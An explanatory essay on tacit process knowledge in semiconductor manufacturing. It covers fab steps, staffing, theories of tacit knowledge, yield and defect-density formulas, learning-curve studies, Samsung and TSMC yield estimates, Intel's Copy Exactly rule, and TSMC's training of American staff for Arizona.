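# Tacit process knowledge in semiconductor manufacturing and how fast AI could acquire it

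## What a chip factory does and what its workers know

Semiconductor factories, called fabs (short for fabrication plants), turn thin discs of silicon, or wafers, into integrated circuits, or chips. Some leading-edge fabs cost more than 20 billion dollars, according to McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent*. A company that can pay for the building and the machines still needs know-how, which engineers and technicians build up over years and write down only in part. The unwritten part is called tacit knowledge. How fast AI systems could acquire it, if they can at all, affects how soon a new company or country could learn to make advanced chips. In the more distant future, it could also affect whether machines can maintain their own supply of chips without skilled people.

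### One wafer's path

A wafer enters the fab blank, in a sealed box with up to 24 others, and this batch, called a lot, travels through the fab together. The process is the full sequence of steps that turns a blank wafer into chips. Each step runs on a tool, the industry's word for a production machine, and has a recipe, meaning the settings for gas flows, power, temperature, time and so on.

To make one layer of a chip, a tool first deposits a thin film on the wafer or grows one by heating the silicon in oxygen or steam. Another tool coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid that dries to a skin. In lithography, a scanner projects light through a patterned plate, called a mask, and a developer washes away part of the resist to leave a stencil. An etching tool, usually with a plasma of reactive gas, then removes the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. At some layers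 the fab instead dopes the exposed areas by firing ions into them, which gives the silicon the electrical properties a transistor needs. *Chip fabrication* (Cafiero, 2025) lists boron, phosphorus and arsenic as typical dopants. The fab then strips off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer, sometimes polishes it flat, and measures the film thickness, the line width or the number of stray particles before starting the next layer.

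According to Kiel University's course text *Process Integration*, a wafer goes through this loop more than 20 times, and even the simplest process, with five masks, takes about 100 steps. Advanced processes repeat the loop far more often. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography scanners, gives a total of "thousands of steps" in its guide *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. A 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, gives "some 5,000", which is a journalist's round number. Any such total depends on whether every clean and measurement is counted.

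Making a 2 nm chip typically takes 120 days, according to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). Names such as 7 nm and 2 nm refer to generations of manufacturing processes, or nodes, and no longer match any particular dimension on the chip. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began producing 2 nm chips in volume in 2025. The 120-day figure comes from a presentation by Rapidus, a young Japanese company that promises to make them in 50 days, or 15 for urgent lots. Rapidus has some reason to make the usual time look long because it is selling speed, but ASML's figure of "more than three months" is not far off.

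If both round numbers hold, a wafer completes a step about every 35 minutes, day and night, for four months. It spends much of that time waiting. Tom's Hardware explains that some tools process many wafers at once but a scanner exposes them one at a time, so the rest of the lot waits. Rapidus wants to process wafers one at a time at every step, even though this uses its tools less efficiently. Waiting slows learning as well as delivery, because an engineer who changes an early step may not see the effect on finished chips for months.

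### Who works there

In older fabs, workers carried boxes of wafers from tool to tool and picked the recipe from a menu. In a modern fab, a carriage on a ceiling track sets the box down at the tool, a robot arm lifts out the wafers, and software checks the state of the tool and selects the recipe. If a film comes out slightly too thick, the software can lengthen the next etch to compensate. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes extending automated transport to link separate fab areas and adding AI to the system that decides which lot goes to which tool. It also lists machine learning for yield analysis, detecting equipment failures, inspecting wafers and "virtual metrology", which means estimating a measurement from a tool's sensor data. The report is the company's own account to investors, and it does not quantify how much human work any of these systems replaced.

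The jobs that remain look roughly like this:

| Job | Work |
|---|---|
| Operator | Watches the flow of lots, responds to alarms, and loads by hand whatever the transport system does not reach |
| Equipment technician | Cleans, maintains and repairs tools |
| Equipment engineer | Makes a type of tool work better and fail less often |
| Process engineer | Develops the recipes for a group of steps and keeps the results stable |
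| Integration engineer | Makes the separate groups of steps work together as one process |
| Yield engineer | Finds out why chips fail and raises the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work |
| Field engineer | Works for the tool maker, and installs and repairs its tools inside customers' fabs |

Integration engineers deal with problems that arise from how process steps affect one another. For example, a film can meet its own specification and still peel off hundreds of steps later because another team changed a cleaning step in between. Neither team's own measurements would show a mistake.

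McKinsey estimates that a leading-edge fab with a capacity of 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month employs between 1,100 and 1,350 engineers and slightly fewer technicians, about 950 to 1,200. If the ends of these ranges correspond, though McKinsey does not say whether they do, a fab with more than twice the output needs only about a quarter more engineers and technicians. This would make sense if much of their work is tuning the process, which takes the same effort however many wafers the fab makes. McKinsey gives no separate figure for operators, and tool makers employ the field engineers, so a fab depends on more people than these figures include.

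TSMC as a whole reports 90,557 employees at the end of 2025: 44,690 professionals, 24,917 technicians, 11,368 assistant engineers and clerks, and 9,582 managers. These figures include people who never work in a fab. Over the year the number of professionals grew by about 10% and the number of technicians by about 2%. The totals are not enough to determine how much of this gap, if any, is due to automation, because TSMC was also expanding research and starting new sites.

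According to McKinsey, most technicians learn on the job or through certificate programmes, while engineers arrive with a degree in a field such as chemical or electrical engineering. Engineers still have more to learn after they are hired. TSMC plans its staff development on the principle that 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and 10% from formal training. Many companies use the same rule of thumb, so it is weak evidence about chipmaking. Still, the average TSMC employee has been there for 8.9 years, even though the company hired more than 9,200 people in 2025.

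### What it means to know something and not be able to say it

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) started from "things that we know but cannot tell", such as how to ride a bicycle or swim. A cyclist can know how to ride and have no idea how she keeps her balance.

In Polanyi's explanation, people can describe what they attend to directly, but they are vague about, or ignorant of, the many details they rely on only while attending to something else. If they switch their whole attention to one of these details, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole. For example, a technician who hears that a vacuum pump is about to fail is attending to the pump's condition, not to pitch or rhythm, and she might do badly if asked to list the sounds that gave it away. Polanyi later summarized the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* with the line people usually quote: "we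 can know more than we can tell".

That sentence does not distinguish between people who cannot tell what they know and people who simply have not told it, a difference that matters greatly to anyone trying to extract a fab's know-how. The sociologist of science Harry Collins drew this distinction in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* by dividing tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

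Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could write down but hasn't. Collins calls it "tacit for no deep reason" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book. The knower may be keeping it secret, or may not realize that the learner needs to hear it. Suppose the manual tells engineers to run four dummy wafers through an etching chamber after each cleaning to restore the usual coating on its walls. The night shift has always run six because four were not enough, but nobody thought to mention it.

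Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. In a fab, it might be the feel for seating a rubber sealing ring and tightening the lid of a vacuum chamber evenly so that air does not leak in. A novice cannot learn this skill just by reading about it. Collins nevertheless thinks science can in principle describe such knowledge explicitly, and a torque wrench already replaces part of the feel for tightening the lid.

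Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person gets it by living in that community. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can do much of the baking but can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. A fab faces the same kind of judgement when a measurement drifts a little and someone must decide whether to stop the tool. The answer depends on how much the customer minds, what a lost day costs this month, and whose hunches have proved right before. Fabs make some of this explicit by writing numerical limits for their tools, but people still have to set the limits and decide when to waive them. Collins holds that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that some future scientific account of social life might change that.

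Any real job mixes all three, and Collins stresses that they feel alike to the learner, who in each case has to spend time with someone who knows. So when a new fab cannot reproduce a result, its engineers do not know in advance whether they lack a forgotten instruction or a judgement that takes years to absorb. Collins's first case, a study of scientists learning to build a new type of laser in the 1970s, is encouraging because he later concluded that much of what they had to pick up from each other was relational.

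Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, observes that Collins finds relational tacit knowledge less interesting in theory than the collective kind. Lynch takes it up because it shows how unclear the border between tacit and explicit can be. In chipmaking, most tacit knowledge may well be relational. TSMC counts 656,387 trade secrets that it registered internally between 2013 and 2025, which are records inside the company but tacit knowledge to a competitor. The count is a weak guide to their value, since TSMC has given its award for outstanding trade secrets to only 3,858 of them, about one in 170.

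Researchers disagree about whether a machine can have tacit knowledge at all. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) sums up the latest exchange. Budding argued in 2025 that large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text, can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, which depends on having the right sort of systematic internal structure. Davies himself had denied that neural networks could qualify. Collins and Thorne replied in 2026 that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge that forms in conversations within small expert groups, and that language models currently have no access to those conversations.

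Budding's argument is about what is inside the network, while Collins and Thorne's is about what information reaches it. A chipmaker only needs its wafers to come out right, so it can leave the definition of tacit knowledge to philosophers. But it can't ignore Collins and Thorne's point, because a model can't learn from what engineers settled at the tool if nobody recorded it.

### Where the knowledge sits

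Where a piece of process knowledge is held therefore matters for an AI system. Broadly speaking, such knowledge is held in recipes and manuals, in machine logs, in people's memory and manual skill, and by suppliers.

Recipes, manuals and logs are files, which can be copied exactly at almost no cost. Logs are also far too large for people to read. If a fab has 1,000 tools and each reports 250 signals once a second, they produce more than 21 billion readings a day, not counting alarms, measurements and technicians' repair notes. Software with access to the fab's computers therefore has an advantage over people. But the public text used to train AI models contains almost none of this material, and the companies that own it guard it closely (TSMC put its spending on information security at more than NT$1 billion in 2025).

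The files also leave out some of what went into them. A recipe records the settings that worked, but usually not the reasons for them or the attempts that failed. Two tools of the same model differ slightly, so a recipe that suits one may need adjusting on the other. TSMC's response is its Super Manufacturing Platform, which Tom's Hardware describes as a central control system that gives TSMC's largest sites the same recipes, tool configurations and measurement routines. TSMC also runs a programme called One Team, in which research and factory staff work together as a new process moves into production. TSMC credits One Team with making technology transfer 20% faster than at the 3 nm node, but did not disclose how long a transfer takes, and Tom's Hardware acknowledges guessing at some of the details. Even so, TSMC evidently finds it worthwhile to have these staff work together, although its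 files are about as good as any company's.

Knowledge that workers hold only in their heads and hands cannot be copied like a file, but some of it can be written down. TSMC describes simple programming tools that its staff use to turn years of manufacturing experience into standard software procedures. Each procedure transfers a little relational knowledge from a person to a computer. This happens one item at a time, because someone has to know each item and someone has to realise that it is worth writing down. A manual skill also needs a hand to carry it out, whether a person's or a robot's.

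Suppliers also hold some of the knowledge that chipmaking depends on. The tool maker knows why a chamber has the shape it has and how the same part failed at other customers' sites. The chemical company knows which impurity varies from batch to batch. TSMC lists five classes of major raw materials (silicon wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases and polishing supplies) and five unnamed suppliers for each. These companies do not share knowledge through documents alone. In 2025 TSMC sent its own experts into suppliers' plants to give managers and front-line workers hands-on training in statistical process control, which uses routine measurements to detect when a machine has begun to drift. An AI system with every file from one chipmaker would still lack most of what the suppliers know, because each supplier has its own guarded files and experienced staff.

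## How a factory learns to make working chips

A fab's know-how affects the share of its chips that work. That share is hard to raise because a chip goes through so many steps. If a process has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 36.8% of the output is good (0.999^1,000). At 99.99% per step, 90.5% is good. With the 5,000 or so steps of an advanced process, even 99.99% per step yields only 61%. To reach 90%, only about one step in 47,000 could fail.

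This arithmetic is greatly simplified, because faults at different steps are not independent, many do no harm, and a fab can redo some steps, for example by stripping off a badly exposed layer of resist and exposing a new one. But it explains how a fab can do every step very well and still throw away most of its chips.

### Yield and defect density

*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) distinguishes line yield, the share of wafers that survive the process, from die yield, the share of chips on those wafers that pass their tests. (A die is a single chip before packaging.) "Yield" alone usually means die yield. A fab can raise die yield by scrapping doubtful wafers early, but this lowers line yield.

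Some chips fail because a stray particle landed in the wrong place. Others fail because a step missed its tolerance and left a film too thick or a line too narrow. Engineers call these misses parametric errors. They are a more serious problem in new processes, whose settings nobody understands well yet.

The usual yield formulas start from the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. If defects land at random and independently of one another, a chip with an area of A square centimetres, on a wafer with defect density D, catches A × D defects on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, then gives the chance that a chip catches none:

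Y = exp(−A × D)

Here Y is the yield, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch may put twenty defects in one corner of a wafer and none elsewhere, and ten defects on one chip do no more harm than one. The negative binomial formula allows for this:

Y = (1 + A × D / a)^(−a)

A, D and Y mean the same as before, and the parameter a describes the clustering, with smaller values meaning stronger clustering. As a grows, the formula approaches the Poisson one. The formula can be derived by assuming that the defect density varies from place to place, following a gamma distribution, and averaging the Poisson yield over that variation.

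The table compares a 1 cm² chip, roughly the size of a phone processor, with an 8 cm² chip, the size of a large AI chip. The value a = 2 is only an illustration.

| Defect density (per cm²) | Chip area | Poisson yield | Negative binomial yield, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 cm² | 90% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 8 cm² | 45% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1 cm² | 61% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 8 cm² | 2% | 11% |

Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, writes that a defect density below 0.5 per cm² is usually good. That may be fair for small chips, but at 0.5 almost no large AI chips would work. TSMC reportedly charges about 30,000 dollars for a 2 nm wafer. A wafer 30 cm across has room for about 88 chips of 8 cm², ignoring the waste at its round edge. By the Poisson formula, the wafer cost per working chip is then about 760 dollars at a defect density of 0.1, and about 18,500 dollars at 0.5. Designers reduce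 this cost by adding spare circuits, and by selling partly defective chips as slower or smaller products.

### One learning cycle

Engineers reduce the defect density by finding causes and removing them, mostly one at a time. Suppose electrical tests at the end of the line show that transistors near the edge of some wafers switch on at too low a voltage. The engineers first check the records and find that most of the bad lots went through the same furnace after a technician replaced a part in it. That furnace grows the oxide layer that insulates a transistor's gate, and an oxide layer that is too thin could cause this fault.

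This is only a clue, because the same lots may also have shared an etcher. So the engineers write down a hypothesis (the furnace now runs slightly cool at the wafer's edge) and split a lot to test it. Of the 25 wafers, nine get the current recipe as a baseline, eight spend slightly longer in the furnace, and eight spend longer still. All 25 then go through the remaining steps together, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the furnace.

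The engineers can measure the oxide's thickness immediately. The electrical results arrive weeks later, and the effect on yield may be too small to detect. To detect a rise in yield from 45% to 47% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real gain), they would need about 9,700 chips in each group. That is around 110 wafers of large AI chips per group if every chip is independent of its neighbours, and more in practice because they aren't. Engineers can get an answer from a handful of wafers by measuring thickness or switching voltage instead, provided that someone knows which measurement matters.

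If the longer time works, the engineer must still take the new setting through formal change control. The engineer presents the results, colleagues responsible for other steps look for side effects, and the fab tries the setting on a few lots before using it on all of them. This is slow, but if everyone could adjust recipes freely, the fab would soon be unable to tell which change had caused which effect.

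TSMC (2026) advertised for a yield engineer in Arizona to do much the same work, and asked for experience with several kinds of inspection tool in a high-volume fab that runs day and night. Someone with only a degree would not know which of a thousand tools to suspect first. AI might help choose which tools to investigate and which experiments to run, but the wafers would still take months to make.

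### How a node matures

TSMC has published defect-density curves for several nodes, usually aligned by the start of mass production. Cutress reports that TSMC's 7 nm process, N7, reached 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after high-volume production started. In August 2020 the 5 nm process, N5, had a defect density of 0.10 to 0.11, lower than N7's at the same stage, and TSMC expected it to fall below 0.10 in the following quarter. For an 8 cm² chip, even the small drop from 0.11 to 0.09 raises the Poisson yield from 41% to 49%.

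N5's good start may have come partly from equipment. Cutress points out that a newer kind of lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, let TSMC replace four steps with one, leaving fewer chances to spoil the chip.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* covers a later chart, which runs from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. On every node, defect density drops steeply as production grows. The article gives no value for N2, the 2 nm process, and is inconsistent about whether N2 was ahead of N5 at the same stage. An image generator also redrew the chart, so its exact shape is unreliable. TweakTown's *TSMC's new 2nm node progressing smoothly* puts N2 level with N5 and ahead of N3 and N7, which is probably right. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026), TSMC still claims that N2's defect density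 is falling faster than N3's did. TSMC has an interest in promoting its own product, but its customers can check the claim against the chips they receive.

TSMC names production volume and product variety as the main drivers of faster improvement. Higher volume lets engineers detect smaller effects, as the split-lot example suggests. Variety helps because designs use different patterns, so one customer's chip may expose a process weakness that another's would not.

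### What experience is worth

Economists have long tried to measure how much chipmakers learn from making chips. For decades the standard figure was that unit cost fell by 28% each time an industry's total output to date doubled. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced this to a 1974 magazine article and a government report, whose figure came from average prices in an investment bank's newsletter. To get a better estimate, they used quarterly data on shipments by 32 firms across seven generations of computer memory chips (DRAM) from 1974 to 1992.

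No firm would publish its costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from the market price and each firm's market share, using a standard model of competition among a few large producers. They then assumed that costs fall with a firm's experience E, defined as

E = Q(firm) + α × [Q(country) − Q(firm)] + γ × [Q(world) − Q(country)]

where each Q is the total number of chips made so far by the firm, by all firms in its country, or by all firms in the world. The weights α and γ say how much a chip made by somebody else counts. If both are zero, firms learn only from their own production. If both are one, knowledge flows freely and it doesn't matter who made the chip.

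Costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled, so ten doublings would bring the cost down to about 11% of where it started. The estimates of α and γ averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a firm learned about three times as much from one more chip of its own as from one more chip made by another firm, at home or abroad. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as much as any one firm, so other firms' output added more to a typical firm's experience than its own output did.

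If a leader has made 100 units, a newcomer has made none, and each of the leader's units counts as 0.3 of a unit for the newcomer, the formula puts the newcomer's cost about 47% above the leader's. The newcomer benefits from the leader's experience, but it can only close the gap by making chips.

These numbers need some caution because output and calendar time rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Irwin and Klenow let costs also fall with time alone, the average learning rate barely changed, but the rate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1% and the rate for the next generation rose from 19% to 32%. They had no data on individual plants and could not tell how knowledge moved between firms. It might have spread through engineers changing jobs, joint ventures or conversation.

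They also found that experience with one generation of chips made a real difference to the next in only two of seven cases. Seven firms entered the market at the 64-kilobit generation without having made the previous one, and five firms left. These results alone would suggest that a latecomer could start level with established firms just by waiting for the next generation.

Other evidence, however, shows that some knowledge carries over between generations, especially when the next process resembles the last one, though it seems to go stale quickly. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) studied EPROMs, erasable memory chips that keep their data without power. It also found that firms learn mainly from their own production, but it described learning between generations as "pervasive". *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) found that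 firms with experience of the preceding generation were more likely to adopt a new process, while older experience made no detectable difference. The study measured whether firms adopted the process, not how well they ran it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14* suggests that experience with N2 is probably helping TSMC with its next transistor generation.

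Counting chips has a deeper problem, because production alone may not teach anyone anything. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) argues that the learning curve comes from deliberate work to improve yields and is not a by-product of volume. The paper measures learning by defect densities, which are much closer than prices to what engineers learn, using data from fabs in a University of California, Berkeley, study. Summarizing an earlier version of the analysis, Appleyard and colleagues report that the rate of improvement did not depend on volume alone. Fabs improved faster when they assigned more engineers to experiments and organized problem-solving, particularly on parametric errors.

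Moving those engineers to a new process slowed the improvement of older processes in the same building. This suggests that skilled engineers' attention was scarce, and software might relieve that kind of scarcity.

Hatch and Mowery also found that a fab loses some knowledge when it hands on a process, because part of what the developers learned applied only where they learned it. Firms did better with a dedicated development fab, development close to the factory, and identical equipment in both. This was not an experiment, and firms that do these things may be well managed in other ways too. Appleyard and colleagues say that differences between firms remained after accounting for all of these practices.

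Fabs that began with high defect densities struggled to catch up with those that began with low ones, and the penalty for a bad start was larger for the most advanced processes. In a simulation using eight processes for 4-megabit memory chips, Appleyard and colleagues found that one early producer's poor yield added almost $14 to the cost of a chip that would have cost about $15 if every chip worked. Reaching the market late cost even more, because prices fell so fast. A firm therefore has to choose between learning more in the development fab and getting to market sooner.

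Their two case studies, of firms given false names, illustrate this choice. "Supreme Technologies" tried a memory process in which about 90% of the steps were new, when 50 to 55% was more usual. Its small development fab had only one of several critical tools, so experiments had to wait, and the project ran about a year late. "Multiplex Electronics" kept at least 70% of its steps from one generation to the next and developed each process in a fab that also made chips for sale. By the time it handed a process over, that fab was making up to seven times as many wafers a week as Supreme's. Multiplex, the more successful firm, had both production volume and engineers in one place, so the two accounts of learning may be less opposed than they look.

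### Samsung and TSMC

Samsung and TSMC buy much of the same equipment, including ASML's scanners, so comparing their yields is a natural way to test whether machines alone are enough. *The Silicon Leash*, a blog essay about how long a superintelligent AI would depend on human chipmakers, puts 3 nm yields in 2025 at over 90% for TSMC and around 50% for Samsung. It attributes the gap to accumulated process knowledge "that exists nowhere in any database". The figures are unverified, and even if they are accurate, they don't show that undocumented knowledge caused the gap.

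Public figures for 2 nm yields are press estimates, mostly from unnamed industry sources. *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* (鲍, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, September 2026) relays estimates from the Korean outlet ChosunBiz that Samsung's yield was about 30% in mid-2025, in the 50s in January 2026, about 55% in August and nearly 60% in late September. PhoneArena's *Samsung Foundry is on the ropes* gives an undated estimate of 60 to 70% for TSMC.

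Other estimates of Samsung's yields vary widely. For November 2025, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Hits 55–60% 2nm Yields* (2025) gives 55–60% and SamMobile (2026) gives 37%, which can hardly both be right. In September 2026, the Russian-language article *Samsung бросает вызов TSMC* (2026) put the yield at about 80%. Some of the variation may come from measuring yield at different stages. TrendForce's *Samsung 2nm Yields Reportedly at ~55%, Below Mass Production Threshold* (2026) reports a Korean newspaper's estimate in the mid-50s that falls to around 40% after back-end processing, the stages that follow the wafer's manufacture.

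The ChosunBiz series also omits chip area, which affects the defect density implied by a given yield. If "nearly 60%" refers to a 1 cm² chip, the yield formulas imply about 0.5 defects per cm², roughly five times what TSMC reported for N5 in 2020. If the chip is 1.5 cm², they imply about 0.34. Either density would be workable for phone chips but would lead to low yields for large AI chips.

Even if the gap is real, it could have causes other than know-how, such as transistor design. In the older FinFET design, the gate that switches the transistor wraps around three sides of an upright fin. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the current path completely, which gives better control but is harder to make. Samsung adopted gate-all-around at 3 nm, while TSMC waited until 2 nm, so the 3 nm comparison is between a new design and a familiar one. At 2 nm both companies use gate-all-around,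 so transistor design can no longer explain much of a gap. Samsung started using the new transistor earlier, yet TSMC appears to have had the better 2 nm launch.

The two companies may not be making comparable products either. Samsung's first 2 nm product is its own phone processor, the Exynos 2600, and a March report by SamMobile (2026) says the yield reaches 60% only for some chips. A company can also raise its yield by relaxing its performance targets, so that more chips pass. Notebookcheck's *Samsung Foundry 2 nm yields improve remarkably with some major caveats* cites a leaker who claims that Samsung did this. This is a rumour, but it fits with tests in which the Exynos 2600 used more power than its Qualcomm rival on the same tasks.

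Production volume is the strongest rival explanation. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5% of the market for contract chipmaking and Samsung had 5.9%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. If their cumulative output had the same ratio, Irwin and Klenow's average learning rates would imply that Samsung's costs were about 37% higher than TSMC's because of the difference in experience alone, even after accounting for what Samsung learns from TSMC. This estimate is rough because market share measures revenue across all nodes and the learning rates come from memory chips of an earlier era. But a cost gap of that size would not require TSMC to have any secret that Samsung's engineers lack.

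Low volume and low yield also reinforce each other, because customers avoid a process with a poor yield, which leaves the manufacturer fewer wafers to learn from. Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, stalled through 2024 and into 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* cites press reports that blamed both missing customers and poor yields. The cycle may now be weakening, since Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle*, reports that Samsung's contract chipmaking business could approach full use in the second half of 2026. If low volume has been holding back Samsung's yields, they should keep improving over the next year or so.

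Samsung's own record is probably the best evidence that machines alone do not produce high yields. If ChosunBiz is even roughly right, Samsung doubled its yield in about 15 months, presumably with much the same tools, so its engineers must have learned something. The comparison with TSMC does not show how much of what they learned is tacit, because TSMC's advantage could just as well be written down in files that Samsung is not allowed to read.

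## Teaching a process to a new factory: TSMC in Arizona and Rapidus in Japan

When a chipmaker moves a process from one of its own fabs to another, engineers at the new site can read every file, order the same machines and call the people who wrote the recipes. If they still struggle, withheld documents are not the reason. These transfers are therefore a better place to look for unwritten know-how than comparisons between rivals such as Samsung and TSMC, where secrecy could also explain the differences.

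### Intel's rule: copy everything

Intel had trouble with its own transfers in the 1980s. In its in-house technology journal, Intel (1998) described a predictable drop in performance each time it moved a new process or product into manufacturing. Yield fell and then slowly recovered, and employees called the pattern the Intel U because of its shape on a graph.

Until about the 1.5-micron generation (a micron is 1,000 nm), a handful of specialists set up each new factory with few rules. They might buy a newer model of a tool, switch suppliers or adapt recipes to local habits, and because the process was fairly simple, they could usually trace any problems. This approach stopped working at 1 micron. One brand-new factory came close to the yields of the development line, but two existing factories that changed the process to suit themselves needed months of emergency work to catch up. At 0.8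 microns, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and reaching equivalent yields took about a year. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) reviewed the 1-micron transfer for Intel and blamed "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output, as engineers at each site changed the process to try to improve it.

Starting with the 0.5-micron generation, Intel used a rule called "Copy Exactly!". A new factory had to copy everything that might affect the process or how people ran it. It could differ from the original only where copying was physically impossible (for example, mains voltage differs between Europe and America) or where a change had an overwhelming competitive benefit.

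Intel took "everything" almost literally. Engineers copied the diameter of the pipes that fed each tool and the number of bends in them, the circuit board and software versions, the suppliers, and even the staff training methods. Both sites worked from the same documents, so that nobody could update one set and forget the other. In a Stanford talk published as STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel leader said the company also copied the paint, the floor tiles and the air conditioning.

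To check a copy, the engineers compared the two factories at four levels, using formal statistical tests:

1. the physical inputs to each tool, such as gas flow, temperature, pressure and electrical power
2. the result of each step, such as a film's thickness or resistance
3. small test structures that combine several steps
4. the finished chips

If the factories differed at any level, the engineers had to look for the cause among the inputs one level down, rather than adjust something until the numbers agreed.

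Suppose a film in the new factory comes out 2% too thin because the deposition chamber is a few degrees too cool. Running the deposition 2% longer would correct the thickness but might leave the film with the wrong density. A later etch might then cut through it at a different speed, and nobody would connect this to the chamber's temperature, because the longer run had removed the only visible sign of the fault.

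An engineer who understands the process well might still think that some differences are harmless. Intel's managers expected this objection and prepared written answers. One explained why Intel did not allow a vacuum pump to be connected through a pipe with fewer bends, even if the pressure in the chamber stayed the same. The pressure might match under ideal conditions but behave differently while the pump was starting up or after it had aged. In an earlier case at Intel, the length of a cooling hose, which few people would have listed as an important variable, had a catastrophic effect on a process.

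Differences also make faults harder to find. If a new factory differs from the old one in 100 ways, the cause of a fault could be any one of those differences or any of the 4,950 pairs, since two harmless changes can do damage together. If it differs in two ways, there is only one pair. In one 0.5-micron transfer, the engineers found a subtle flaw in the chips' metal wiring. Because they had copied nearly everything, there were only two possible causes, and within a week a simple experiment traced the flaw to a mistyped number in a recipe. Intel thought the search would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

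Many engineers at Intel disliked the rule, because engineers earn their reputations by improving things. The speaker at Stanford recalled that when someone asked whether they would get to vote on it, he counted 21 people in the room and told them that they would, and that he had 22 votes. Anyone could still propose an improvement, but every site running the process had to adopt any change together, normally within a week.

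Copying everything makes sense when nobody can list what matters, because it transfers unwritten instructions (Collins's relational tacit knowledge) without anyone having to notice them. A factory that copies its parent's hoses gets the right hose length even if no one at either site knows the length matters. Copying is less effective at transferring judgement and manual skill, which is why Intel also sent engineers from both sites to audit each other's lines.

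According to Intel, the new method let two new factories match the parent's yield at 0.5 microns, and by 0.25 microns new factories routinely matched it from their first test wafers. These are Intel's own before-and-after comparisons, and its tools and staff were presumably also improving over the same years. Still, going from a year's lag to none is a large improvement, and the typing error shows how the rule could have produced it. Intel also warned against using Copy Exactly to develop a process, because development requires freedom to experiment, so the rule works only when there is already a factory worth copying.

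### RCA and ITRI

Taiwan's chip industry began with a process transferred from abroad. In March 1976 the American electronics company RCA licensed an older chip process, with features of about 7 microns, to Taiwan's government-backed Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* puts the price at $10 million. According to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024), the planners wanted more than a turn-key plant, so the deal included a year's training in design, manufacturing and quality control. ITRI sent 19 young engineers, in four teams, to RCA sites in different states while it built a demonstration factory at home. One of them, Chintay Shih, told Taiwan Today that his job was to absorb RCA's technology and turn it into standard operating procedures that would work in Taiwan. The factory opened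 on 29 October 1977. Taipei Times' *Oct. 27 to Nov. 2* (2025) reports that the hosts forgot to give guests protective clothing, and that it took two months to get their dust out of the clean room. Asterisk reports that within six months the factory had a yield of 70%, against 50% at RCA's own plants. Shih, who ran the factory, remembered overtaking RCA "in a few years", so it may have taken longer than six months. By either account ITRI surpassed RCA, though with a process that was already old and presumably well understood.

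### TSMC in Arizona

In May 2020 TSMC agreed to build a fab near Phoenix, Arizona. When construction began in 2021, the company flew about 600 newly hired Americans to Tainan in southern Taiwan to train at Fab 18, then its most advanced mass-production plant. Training usually lasted one to two years, according to the news site Rest of World, which interviewed more than 20 current and former employees in 2024. Americans and Taiwanese agreed that the training was largely insufficient, though all the interviewees spoke anonymously and unhappy employees may have been more willing to talk.

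Language was the first obstacle. Staff at Fab 18 held nearly all their meetings in Mandarin or Taiwanese, and the Americans found the production guidelines hard to read. Security rules stopped them from uploading work documents to a translation service, so one engineer copied the Chinese characters by hand into a handwriting-recognition program, which did not work very well. Each American was supposed to have a Taiwanese "buddy", but some buddies were too busy and others had just come from different production lines. One manager told a trainee to follow the daily handover meeting by reading the slides.

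Several of the Americans also said they mostly watched and rarely handled a problem themselves. One compared it to watching a teacher solve hundreds of mathematics problems without ever trying one. If Polanyi and Collins are right about skills, the trainees were missing the most important part, practice. Dozens of trainees or more quit before finishing. TSMC introduced a retention bonus in 2022, and late that year the remaining Americans began moving to Phoenix, along with hundreds of Taiwanese colleagues who would help install tools and prepare for production.

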